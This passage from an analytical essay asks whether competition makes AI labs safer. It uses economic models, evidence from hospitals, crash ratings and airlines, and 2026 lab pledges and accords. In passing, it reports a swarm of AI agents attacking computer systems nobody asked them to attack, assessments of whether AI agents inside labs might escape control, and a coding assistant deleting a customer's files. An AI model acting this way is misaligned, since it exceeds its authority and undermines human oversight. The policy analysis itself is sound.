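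Governments imposed other restrictions. Within days of Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounted that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, then released it to everyone on July 9. Since August, companies have been able to submit their strongest models voluntarily for up to 30 days of government review before release. The scheme may make waiting less of a disadvantage if the main competitors wait too, but Nolan reported that it appears to leave out models whose weights anyone can download. These restrictions show that companies can survive a delay, but not how long they would have waited by choice.

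*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed part of their training to improve safety after the hacking incidents. The part they slowed was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. This is a more direct sacrifice than extra spending because it delays the work that makes models more capable. They did it in the same year that Amodei called for the industry to slow down. But the incidents were serious and embarrassing, and another might have hurt the companies more than the delay.

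The Chinese lab Moonshot gave up some of a model's hacking ability for safety. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer can't recall a downloaded model or monitor its use, so limiting what the model learns in training is one of the few safeguards likely to last.

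Moonshot faced intense competition and still gave up some performance, which counts against the idea that rivalry forces every lab to maximise capability. The commercial cost may have been small, though. Most customers want a model to write software rather than attack it, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led the downloadable models on a general index in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot may also have wanted to reassure governments. The safeguard was also partial, since even after the cut the new model was much better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored only 33% on the same test.

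Rivals have also sometimes submitted to the same scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a joint assessment of the risk that AI agents inside their companies might escape control, which METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Some labs have since let outside evaluators work inside the company.

### What no company publishes

Many writers treat it as settled that competition reduces safety work at AI labs. For example, *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) states that competition gives companies an incentive to race ahead at the expense of thorough safety practices, but it cites earlier papers and presents no new data. It also argues that labs are too secretive for outsiders to verify safety claims, and the same secrecy makes its claim about competition hard to test.

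No frontier lab publishes consistent yearly figures for its safety budget, its safety staff and the share of its computing power that goes to safety. None regularly reports how long it planned to test each model, how long it actually tested, and which tests it shortened or dropped. Cotra makes a similar point about test results, noting that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control.

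A lab could publish much of this without helping its competitors, who would learn little about how to build a model from the number of weeks it spent testing one last year. If it also published a record of why it changed each test schedule, outsiders could tell whether a test ended early because software had finished the work or because a rival had announced a launch. At present they mostly have to rely on anonymous employees for that information.

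## When does competition make products safer?

If customers could see how carefully each company tests its products, some would choose the more careful one. A firm that skipped tests would lose sales to safer rivals and might also lose lawsuits. A monopolist faces less of this pressure because its customers have no alternative. Some critics explain Facebook's retreat from its early privacy promises this way.

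Whether competition makes products safer depends on what customers can observe, who gets hurt and how firms compete. Hospitals provide the best test because England introduced competition between them twice, under different rules, and researchers measured death rates both times.

### Why a reputation needs a profit

Buyers often can't judge safety until after they have paid. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the fear of losing customers is enough to keep a firm honest without a court or regulator to enforce its promises. In their model, buyers discover a product's quality by using it and immediately tell everyone else. A firm can therefore pass off a bad product as a good one for only one period before it loses all those buyers.

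Even instant exposure doesn't always stop a firm from cheating on quality. Under perfect competition, rivals push the price down to the average cost of making the good product. An honest firm then earns nothing beyond its costs, so it loses nothing when its customers leave, and cheating once earns more than staying honest. Buyers who understand this refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality, so the better product disappears, even though people would have paid for it if they could trust firms to supply it.

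Suppose a good product costs $100 to make, and a bad one that looks the same costs $80. Let *p* be the price and *r* the interest rate over the time between one purchase and the next. If a cheat sells as many units as an honest firm, honesty is worth (*p* − 100)/*r* per unit and cheating is worth (*p* − 80)/(1 + *r*). Honesty pays at least as well if

*p* − 100 ≥ *r* × 20.

To deter cheating, the firm's profit on each unit must be at least the saving from cheating times the interest rate over the period between purchases. If cheating saves $20 a unit and interest is 5% a year, that is $1 for a product people buy every year and about $12.60 for one they buy every ten years. Klein and Leffler also let a cheating firm increase its output, which raises the required profit.

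Competition lets customers switch to another firm, but it can also remove the profit that a firm would lose if they switched. A firm that has spent money on something it can't resell, such as brand advertising, still has that investment to lose, so Klein and Leffler see heavy advertising as a sign of reliability. Makers of generic drugs have less incentive to maintain quality than the firms in the model, because their margins are thin and patients often can't tell a bad batch from a good one even after taking it.

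### English hospitals that competed on price

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) pays for hospital care from taxes and treats patients free of charge. In 1991 the government separated the public bodies that bought care from the hospitals that provided it, and made the hospitals compete for contracts at negotiated prices. Buyers could see how long patients waited but had little information about the quality of treatment.

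Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), in *Competition and Quality*, compared hospitals with several others within a 30-minute drive to hospitals with few nearby. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and discouraged it after 1997, so any effect should have grown and then faded. They measured quality by the death rate after heart attacks. Ambulances generally take these patients to the nearest suitable hospital, so sicker patients don't raise a good hospital's death rate by choosing to go there.

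Death rates were higher in the more competitive areas, and the gap was largest around 1995. Over the whole period, the extra deaths more than cancelled out the improvement from better medical technology. In the later journal version, *Competition and quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage also found that competition shortened waiting times. Hospitals seem to have moved effort from lowering death rates, which buyers couldn't see, to shortening waiting times, which they could. Propper and colleagues accept that overall quality might still have risen if hospitals improved the services for which they were competing.

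Such a large effect on deaths is a little surprising, given other research. *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?* (Bevan and Skellern, 2011) reviews evaluations that found the market had changed very little, because its incentives were weak and its constraints were strong.

### English hospitals that competed at fixed prices

From 2006, patients who needed a planned operation could choose between at least four hospitals. The government now set the price of almost every treatment, so a hospital couldn't attract patients by being cheaper.

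| | 1991 to 1997 | After 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Negotiated | Fixed by the government |
| Who chose the hospital | Mostly public buyers | Patients, with their doctors |
| Published information on quality | Very little | Waiting times, and from 2007 infection and death rates |
| Could hospitals keep a surplus? | No | Yes, if they had earned more independence |

*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared about 160 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. It measured competition with a concentration index, the sum of the squares of the hospitals' percentage market shares. A market with one hospital scores 10,000, and a market with four equal hospitals scores 2,500. A good hospital may draw patients from far away, which would make its market look more competitive than it is. To avoid this, the study used market shares predicted by a model of patients' choices.

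Before the reform, death rates were higher where hospitals had more competition, but afterwards they were lower. The researchers estimated that a market 10% less concentrated had 2.46% fewer deaths among heart attack patients, which would reduce the average death rate of 13.2% by about a third of a percentage point. Deaths from all causes fell by about 0.7%. Patients also left hospital sooner, and spending didn't rise. The researchers found no effect when they repeated the analysis for 2001 and 2003, before the reform. According to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), the published version of the study found that heart attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least.

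The heart attack result is somewhat fragile. It shrinks by about 45% when the analysis includes hospitals with few heart attack patients and gives them less weight. Without adjustments for patients, staff and local health, the effect on heart attack deaths in hospital is no longer statistically significant, although the effect on all deaths is significant.

Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, reached a similar conclusion from individual patient records. Heart attack death rates began to fall faster in more competitive areas after mid-2006. For each standard deviation of extra competition, the rate fell by about 0.31 percentage points more a year, from an average of 13.8%. Cooper and colleagues explain that Klein and Leffler's mechanism might work for surgery, even though patients seldom buy it twice, because family doctors act as the repeat customers.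 A doctor refers many patients to the same hospitals, hears how they fared and can send the next one elsewhere.

### Did the second reform really save lives?

Critics asked why a choice of hospital for planned operations would help people who arrive by ambulance. One possible answer is that competition improves the management of the whole hospital. Bevan and Skellern describe a study in which one extra rival was associated with better management and 9.5% fewer heart attack deaths. The study looked at areas with closely contested parliamentary seats, where governments avoid closing hospitals. But those hospitals might have done better simply because they were safe from closure.

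Bevan and Skellern also found no significant relation between a hospital's overall death rate and how much its hernia and hip patients benefited from surgery. Death rates may therefore be a poor measure of the quality of the operations for which hospitals were competing. The government was also running a national programme to improve heart care in the same years. Gaynor and colleagues' result survived when they left out heart attack deaths, so the heart programme can't fully explain it.

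A commentary from the Health Foundation, a British charity, argued that the studies overestimated the benefits, partly because they assumed that statistical adjustments could remove differences between patients. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* by distinguishing between types of heart attack and stroke and by following patients until early 2011. They estimated that the reform reduced deaths after hip fractures by 0.62 percentage points, from an average of 3.5%, although the true effect could plausibly be close to zero. They found no statistically significant effect on deaths from heart attacks or strokes.

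The results for planned operations conflict. Gaynor, Propper and Seiler, in *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality*, found that the reform saved lives among heart bypass patients. But Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that hospitals with more rivals reduced the quality of hip and knee replacements. They think the likely reason is that hospitals lost money on these operations at the fixed price, which gave them little reason to attract more patients.

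The contrast between the two reforms fits the theory that price competition damages quality that buyers can't see. It doesn't prove that fixed prices made the difference, because in the 2000s budgets were also growing much faster and patients had more information. The evidence of harm in the 1990s and of benefit after 2006 comes largely from heart attack deaths. Only the evidence of benefit has been closely re-examined, and that weakened it. Competition at fixed prices probably made some hospital care safer, but its effect on heart attack deaths is uncertain.

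### Crash ratings

Car buyers can't judge for themselves how a car will behave in a crash. The US government began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s and adopted a five-star scale in the 1990s. Euro NCAP, a European testing programme, published its first ratings in 1997. Carmakers complained that its standards were too strict for any car to earn four stars, but Volvo earned four within months. The Rover 100 got one star, and Rover soon stopped making it.

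The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found that drivers of cars with its top rating in a frontal crash test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with its lowest. But it's hard to say how much of the improvement in car safety came from carmakers competing for better ratings, because governments were tightening safety rules at the same time.

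Carmakers improved what the tests measured. In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and many manufacturers strengthened their cars. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had top ratings for the driver's side. Only one would have earned a top rating on the passenger's side.

Ratings also encourage carmakers to protect buyers more than the people their cars might hit. Until 2009, Euro NCAP scored pedestrian protection separately, so a carmaker could advertise five stars for occupant protection even if the car did badly on pedestrian protection. Extra weight also protects a car's occupants but increases the risk to others. Anderson and Auffhammer estimated in *Pounds That Kill* (2014) that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 47%.

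### Airlines after deregulation

In 1978 the United States let airlines set their own fares and routes but kept its federal safety rules. The accident rate continued its long decline, although many people had feared that fare wars would lead airlines to neglect maintenance. The economist Nancy Rose reviewed the research in *Fear of Flying?* (1992) and found no evidence that deregulation had made flying more dangerous. Better aircraft and continued safety regulation may have hidden some harm, though, because nobody can observe how safe flying would have become if fares had stayed regulated.

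In an earlier study, *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Rose examined 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that those with lower profits tended to have more accidents, especially if they were small. This fits Klein and Leffler's model, since an airline with little profit has little to lose. But an airline short of cash might skimp on maintenance even if it valued its reputation highly, and bad managers could cause both low profits and accidents.

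Investors seem to expect an airline to lose business after a crash that was its fault. *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) found that share prices fell after crashes that were the airline's fault but not after others. However, a firm can sometimes escape its reputation. In 1996, a crash killed 110 people on a flight run by the low-cost airline ValuJet. The following year, ValuJet merged with a smaller airline and took that airline's name, AirTran. Klein and Leffler's model rules this out by assuming that a firm that cheats can't return to the industry under a new name.

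### Safety in an AI supply chain

Some AI customers notice safety failures because the failures cost them money. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. In Tsoy's model, several firms like these buy access to one provider's AI model. The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for. Each firm then negotiates a fee, optionally adds its own safety training, and competes for customers.

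A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain to the firm but not to the industry as a whole, so firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

The table applies Tsoy's formulas to a case where the firms' products are moderately similar and the provider contributes little safety training. The figures show how much safety training each firm's model receives, with the level when two firms compete set at 100.

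| Number of firms | Level the firms choose | Level that maximises industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

Safety falls as more firms enter the market, because each firm then sells less and so gains less from preventing accidents. Even so, competition keeps safety above the level that would be most profitable for the industry as a whole.

The provider, by contrast, spends more as the number of firms grows, because one improvement to its model helps every customer and each additional firm gives it another fee to raise. At first this spending only replaces training that the firms would have paid for themselves. Once the provider does more training than the firms would have chosen, they stop adding their own, and total safety rises with each new firm. The provider may still spend too little, because bargaining leaves part of the benefit with its customers.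 If it charges by usage, it also spends less when competition is stronger because the firms' products are more alike.

These results don't carry over easily to the race between frontier labs. The competition in Tsoy's model is between the provider's customers, not between providers. An extension with several providers leaves safety spending unchanged, but it assumes that customers find it hard to switch and includes no reward for releasing an AI first. In the model, safety training never delays a release or makes the AI less useful, and the firms pay for their accidents. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. The model gives a good reason to expect providers to fix errors that embarrass their business customers, but Tsoy doesn't test this against data.

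### Did Anthropic start a race to the top?

A lab might also compete directly for the trust of customers, staff and governments. Anthropic has long argued that this can produce a race to the top, in which labs copy or outdo each other's safety practices. An offer it made in September 2026 is a useful test of that argument. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, asked frontier labs to let independent teams check their safety work from inside their offices, and Anthropic promised its own evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings.

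*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that within about a day, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but the article reports no matching promise from him.

Both labs then took practical steps. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

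The order of events fits a race to the top. OpenAI's promise came too soon after Anthropic's for the two to be unrelated, and Anthropic's example probably influenced the timing, and perhaps how much access OpenAI offered. But OpenAI might have done something similar anyway. Altman said that pacing AI development had been a main topic inside the company for weeks, and OpenAI had been working with METR on a longer assessment since the spring.

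Hosting embedded evaluators also burdens a lab less than delaying a model. Evaluators take up staff time and may publish something embarrassing, as METR's critical reviews of Anthropic show, but their right to publish doesn't let them stop a release. A lab matching a rival's costly delay would be stronger evidence of a race to the top.

Fast copying also weakens the commercial reason to be the first to adopt a safety measure. If a measure costs $50 million and wins $10 million of extra business a month, a lab profits only if its rivals take more than five months to copy it. A lab that cares only about profit would therefore choose measures that are cheap or hard to copy, though one that cares about the industry's safety might welcome being copied sooner.

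Labs can also copy each other in weakening safety commitments. After Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied further development to safety measures, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable ones within eight months. By 2026 the leading labs had weakened their promises to pause development.

### Which conditions does a rare catastrophe meet?

Competition is most likely to make products safer when buyers can see how safe a product is, when they would suffer any harm themselves, and when firms aren't competing mainly on price or speed. The markets examined so far meet these conditions to different degrees.

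| Market | Can buyers see safety? | Who is harmed? | Main form of competition | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, 1990s | Hardly | Patients | Price and waiting times | Worse |
| Hospitals after 2006 | Partly | Patients | Quality at a fixed price | Better for some care |
| Crash protection for occupants | Yes, through ratings | Buyers and passengers | Price, features and ratings | Better |
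| Generic drugs | No | Patients | Price | Worse for some drugs |
| Emissions tests | Yes, but owners want a pass | The public | Leniency | Worse |

Price competition does much less damage when buyers can see quality. In Klein and Leffler's model, fully informed buyers can get any level of quality at the cost of producing it, because a firm that offers lower quality can't charge the price of higher quality. Carmakers, for example, compete hard on price but still advertise their safety star ratings.

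Many everyday AI failures meet the conditions fairly well. A company whose coding assistant deletes its files will notice, bear the loss and perhaps change supplier. Competition should push labs to prevent such failures, unless customers care more about getting the newest model first.

Buyers find a rare catastrophe much harder to foresee. Klein and Leffler assume that a cheat is exposed after one period. Suppose instead that a firm's shortcut is exposed with probability *q* in each period, and that the firm cheats until then. The profit per unit needed to keep it honest is then *r* × 20/*q*. At 5% interest, that is $1 if exposure is certain, $10 if the chance is one in ten, and $100 if it is one in a hundred. The last figure would double the product's price. As in the two-firm game, a disaster that ruins every firm also removes the reward for being careful.

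The harm would also fall mostly on people who aren't the lab's customers. Even a customer who fully understood the danger would gain almost no protection by switching to a safer chatbot, because the careless lab would keep operating and could still cause a catastrophe. A safer car, by contrast, protects the person who buys it. Meanwhile, frontier labs compete largely on how capable their models are and how soon they release them.

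Embedded evaluators could make some of this danger visible. That would help most if governments, insurers or large customers acted on their findings, just as Waymo benefited when regulators, not passengers, took its careless rivals off the road. But competing on published safety scores can also tempt a lab to neglect safety work that the scores don't measure, like the carmakers that strengthened only the driver's side.

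## Can a company's promise that depends on its rivals slow a race?

A lab that slows down alone may lose its lead, so it might offer to slow down only if its rivals do too. This is a conditional commitment, a promise whose terms depend on what rivals do. A unilateral commitment, such as Anthropic's promise in September 2026 to let in outside evaluators, holds whatever rivals do. In theory, a conditional commitment can stop a race even between firms that care only about profit, but AI labs have mostly used conditions to reserve the right to be less careful.

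### How a condition changes the choice

In the two-firm game, each firm expected 50 if both were careful and 40 if both went fast. A firm that was careful alone expected only 18, while its fast rival expected 72. Suppose each firm can now bind itself to be careful as long as its rival is careful, and to go fast as soon as its rival does. If the firms see each other's choices immediately, one firm's expected payoffs become:

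| | Rival makes the promise | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes the promise | 50 | 40 |
| Firm goes fast | 40 | 40 |

A firm that makes this promise loses nothing if its rival goes fast, because it then goes fast too. If the rival has made the same promise, the firm gets 50 instead of 40. Each firm only has to believe that the other will notice a breach and respond. It doesn't have to like its rival or care about the public.

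A promise that depends on rivals can slow a race only if both firms understand the trigger in the same way. "We will slow down if our rivals do" leaves open which rivals count, what slowing down means and who decides. Such an arrangement is also vulnerable to mistakes. If one apparent breach ends it for good, and there is a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, it has only a 29% chance of lasting two years.

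The firms also need a way to check on each other. Suppose a firm cheats in secret, and its expected payoff is a weighted average of 72 for the part of the race before its rival notices and 40 for the rest. The firm gains by cheating if its rival takes more than about 31% of the race to notice, or between five and six months of an 18-month race.

Finally, breaking the promise has to leave a firm worse off. If the rival notices only after the race is over, its response comes too late to hurt the cheat, so a penalty is needed instead. Cheating raises the firm's payoff by 22, so a fine above 22 deters a firm that is sure to be caught. If the chance of being caught is one in four, the fine has to be above 88, nearly the whole prize.

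### Conditions that loosen safety

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Following the clause would improve safety by removing a competitor when the race is closest. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and shares its values, and there is no public sign that it has ever invoked the clause.

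Later conditions mostly work in the other direction, letting a company weaken or withhold protections if its rivals lack them. In a note added to its safety policy in October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its own requirements if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

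OpenAI followed in April 2025 with a revised safety framework that allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for some dangers, such as a chatbot giving instructions for making a poison. If one chatbot already gives them to anyone, a second company's refusal protects few people. The reasoning is much weaker for a model that might escape human control, because each additional unsafe model adds another chance of disaster. The clauses also let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards, as in Polborn's model, where the firm most eager to win sets the level of risk and the others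 match it.

A company's threat to loosen its safeguards if a rival does so first can still deter the rival, but only if the rival would suffer from the response. A lab that drops its filters against biological weapons mainly endangers the public, so a reckless competitor has little reason to fear that response.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures weren't ready for a more dangerous model, whatever competitors did. The new policy removed that commitment. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular risk reports and a published safety roadmap. Time magazine reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's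 chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

This condition depends mainly on Anthropic's position and only indirectly on how its rivals behave. The promise calls for restraint when restraint is easiest, since a firm with a comfortable lead can wait without losing it, and requires no delay when the labs are almost level and the pressure is greatest. If rivals slowed down, Anthropic's lead would grow and the condition would be easier to meet. But they couldn't count on Anthropic to slow down in return, because its own leaders judge both the lead and the risk.

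### Nine vaccine makers and a regulator

On September 8, 2020, the chief executives of nine companies developing COVID-19 vaccines, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, signed a joint pledge to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after a large, late-stage trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. President Trump had been suggesting that a vaccine might be ready before the November election, and many Americans feared that the decision would be rushed for political reasons.

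The pledge wasn't formally conditional, because no company could withdraw if another broke it. But all nine made the same promise at the same time, so none had to fear that its restraint would give another signatory a head start.

The FDA's rules made the promise much easier to keep. In June 2020 the agency had said that a vaccine should prevent disease, or make it less severe, in at least 50% of recipients. In October it asked companies to follow at least half of a trial's participants for two months after their last dose. A company that applied early would probably have gained nothing, because the FDA could refuse the application. Pfizer's chief executive said publicly that the two-month requirement ruled out applying before the third week of November. Pfizer applied on November 20, and the FDA authorised its vaccine three weeks later.

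It is therefore hard to say how much the pledge changed. The companies might have waited for the FDA's requirements anyway. But the pledge probably made it harder for politicians to push the FDA into accepting weak evidence, because no large manufacturer was willing to submit any.

### Amodei's three steps

The best-known proposal for slowing AI came from Anthropic's chief executive in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack.

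Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who have continuing, employee-like access to each frontier lab. Next, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said the steps need not come strictly in that order.

Anthropic's only immediate commitment was to the evaluators. It left the limits on progress to agreements that would also bind its competitors, and some of these agreements would need government support because of antitrust law. Amodei argued for this condition on the grounds that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. The evaluators are meant to provide a way to check compliance.

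Sam Altman replied that he agreed about the need to "pace the frontier", Constantin reported, but the specific step he promised to match was the one involving evaluators. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk also voiced support. In an open letter, over 1,300 computer scientists asked Washington to back international work on the tools that pacing would need, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

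David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, answered that the labs were free to slow down by themselves. He was right that no law obliges a lab to race, but a firm in the two-firm game expects a payoff of only 18 if it is careful alone. Public agreement among the labs' leaders is also weak evidence that they will slow down, because firms can sincerely prefer joint restraint and still race.

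### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls they agreed to:

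- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks that those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The six companies already had several of the practices in place, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

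The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Gan points out that it contains no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish the audit results and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

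The table compares the accord with the earlier promises.

| Promise | Condition | Who checks | Penalty in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI | OpenAI | None |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | None |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Anthropic leads and considers the risk significant | Anthropic | None |
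| Vaccine pledge, 2020 | None, but all nine promised the same | Regulators | None, but regulators could refuse approval |
| White House Accord, 2026 | None | Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees | None |

The accord has better checks than the labs' own conditional clauses, but those checks cover safety controls, not speed. Gan's model, in which three labs race through a takeoff period, gives a rough estimate of their possible effect. If the audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The labs would offset part of the benefit by raising the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%, because they would find each step less dangerous. With the same 25% safety share and a common rule on research, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

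The model explains why better safety controls might leave the race almost unchanged, since each lab would still gain as much by getting ahead. It doesn't measure how well audits work, and its figures aren't forecasts.

### What Anthropic did alone

In November 2026 Anthropic took some unilateral steps to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier more generally. Anthropic then adopted a small version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

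Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that it had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

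Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic adopted. The difference is a rough guide to how much more careful a lab says it would be if its rivals had to do the same, which outsiders can almost never observe. The guide is imprecise because Anthropic called the 14 days an experiment and may lengthen the wait, and because a company can recommend a strict law while expecting Congress to pass a weaker one.

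Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, judges the promise hopelessly inadequate. Häggström optimistically supposes that Anthropic would release six more generations of models once AI began to improve itself. Waits of 14 days each would total 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days each would total about 12 to 18 months. These totals overstate the slowdown, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

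Postponing the training was a larger sacrifice, and it gives Sacks's answer some support. Anthropic slowed down without an agreement, a law or a matching promise from OpenAI. But Anthropic was among the leaders, so it could wait more easily, and six weeks is too short to show what it would do if a delay meant losing the lead.

### How much can one lab's restraint achieve?

The economists at Chicago are fairly hopeful that a promise by a single firm can slow a race. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, in their model, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too. That makes the race safer and can leave every firm better off. Presumably a firm has less need to spend on speed when its rival is moving more slowly.

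The Chicago result is about which direction rivals move in, and Gan's results are mostly about how far they move and how much danger remains, so the two conflict less than they appear to.

| In Gan's model | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three labs race | 75% |
| One lab almost stops capability research | 57% |
| All three slow down enough to delay arrival by 12 months | 47% |
| All three almost stop capability research | 6% |

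When one lab almost stops, the other two slow down, cutting their research share from 50% to 35%. But they are still racing each other, and an accident at either would ruin all three. One lab's restraint therefore achieves only 27% of the reduction that the same restraint by all three would achieve. A one-year delay by all three labs does more good than a near-total stop by one.

Rivals may also respond in the wrong direction. In Gan's model, rivals answer a small slowdown by one lab with a slowdown of their own only if

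Π/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2),

where *N* is the number of labs, Π is the prize for winning and *B* is what each lab keeps whoever wins. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times what each lab keeps, and with five, more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller than that, the rivals speed up. Gan's main calibration has three labs and a ratio of exactly three, so the other labs don't react at all to a very small slowdown. One lab's promise is therefore more likely to slow its rivals in an industry of two labs than in a crowded one.

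Another difference, which matters more for conditional commitments, is that the restrained lab in Gan's model keeps its promise whatever happens. Every lab also chooses its research share only once, so none can warn the others that it will speed up again if they do. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge by all three labs would not hold, because once the others had slowed down, each would gain by speeding up.

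When Fudenberg and Koh let the firms watch each other and respond, a pledge of that kind can hold. Both firms keep to the safe pace as long as neither has exceeded it, and if either does, both race forever. The threat of that race is enough to enforce the pledge, without a law or fine, whenever each firm would earn more from permanent restraint than from a permanent race. In the earlier example, where a month of full-speed development raised a firm's profits by 4% and lowered its rival's by 2%, this condition requires a monthly hazard of at least 1%.

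The threat to race forever is less convincing in real life, because carrying it out would also hurt the firm that had kept its promise. After a breach, both firms would have reason to make a new truce, and a firm that expects one has less to fear from cheating.

### When progress is hidden

A lab may use its strongest model internally for months before outsiders know what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by assuming that a firm's progress becomes visible only after a fixed lag, when it deploys the result. A firm that cheats can build a lead during the lag, so a longer lag makes cheating more attractive.

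Their formula gives the longest lag at which the safe pace holds. The table applies it to the same example, assuming firms discount future profits by 3% a month.

| Monthly hazard when capabilities are ahead of safety | Longest lag at which firms can keep to the safe pace |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | They can't, however short the lag |
| 1.1% | 5 months |
| 1.2% | 11 months |
| 1.5% | 31 months |
| 2% or more | Any lag |

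Secrecy undermines restraint most when the danger is only just high enough to make holding back worthwhile. When the danger is very high, a firm that secretly races ahead risks too much of its own future, so its rival doesn't need to watch it. A short lag makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. At every lag there is also an equilibrium in which both firms race because each expects the other to.

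Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag, but only if rivals learn what the evaluators find. METR now has staff or agreements at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is well placed to compare them. But to tell whether Anthropic was keeping to an agreed pace, a competitor would need some of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of its research. The labs would probably have to let METR confirm publicly that each was within a limit, without publishing the details.

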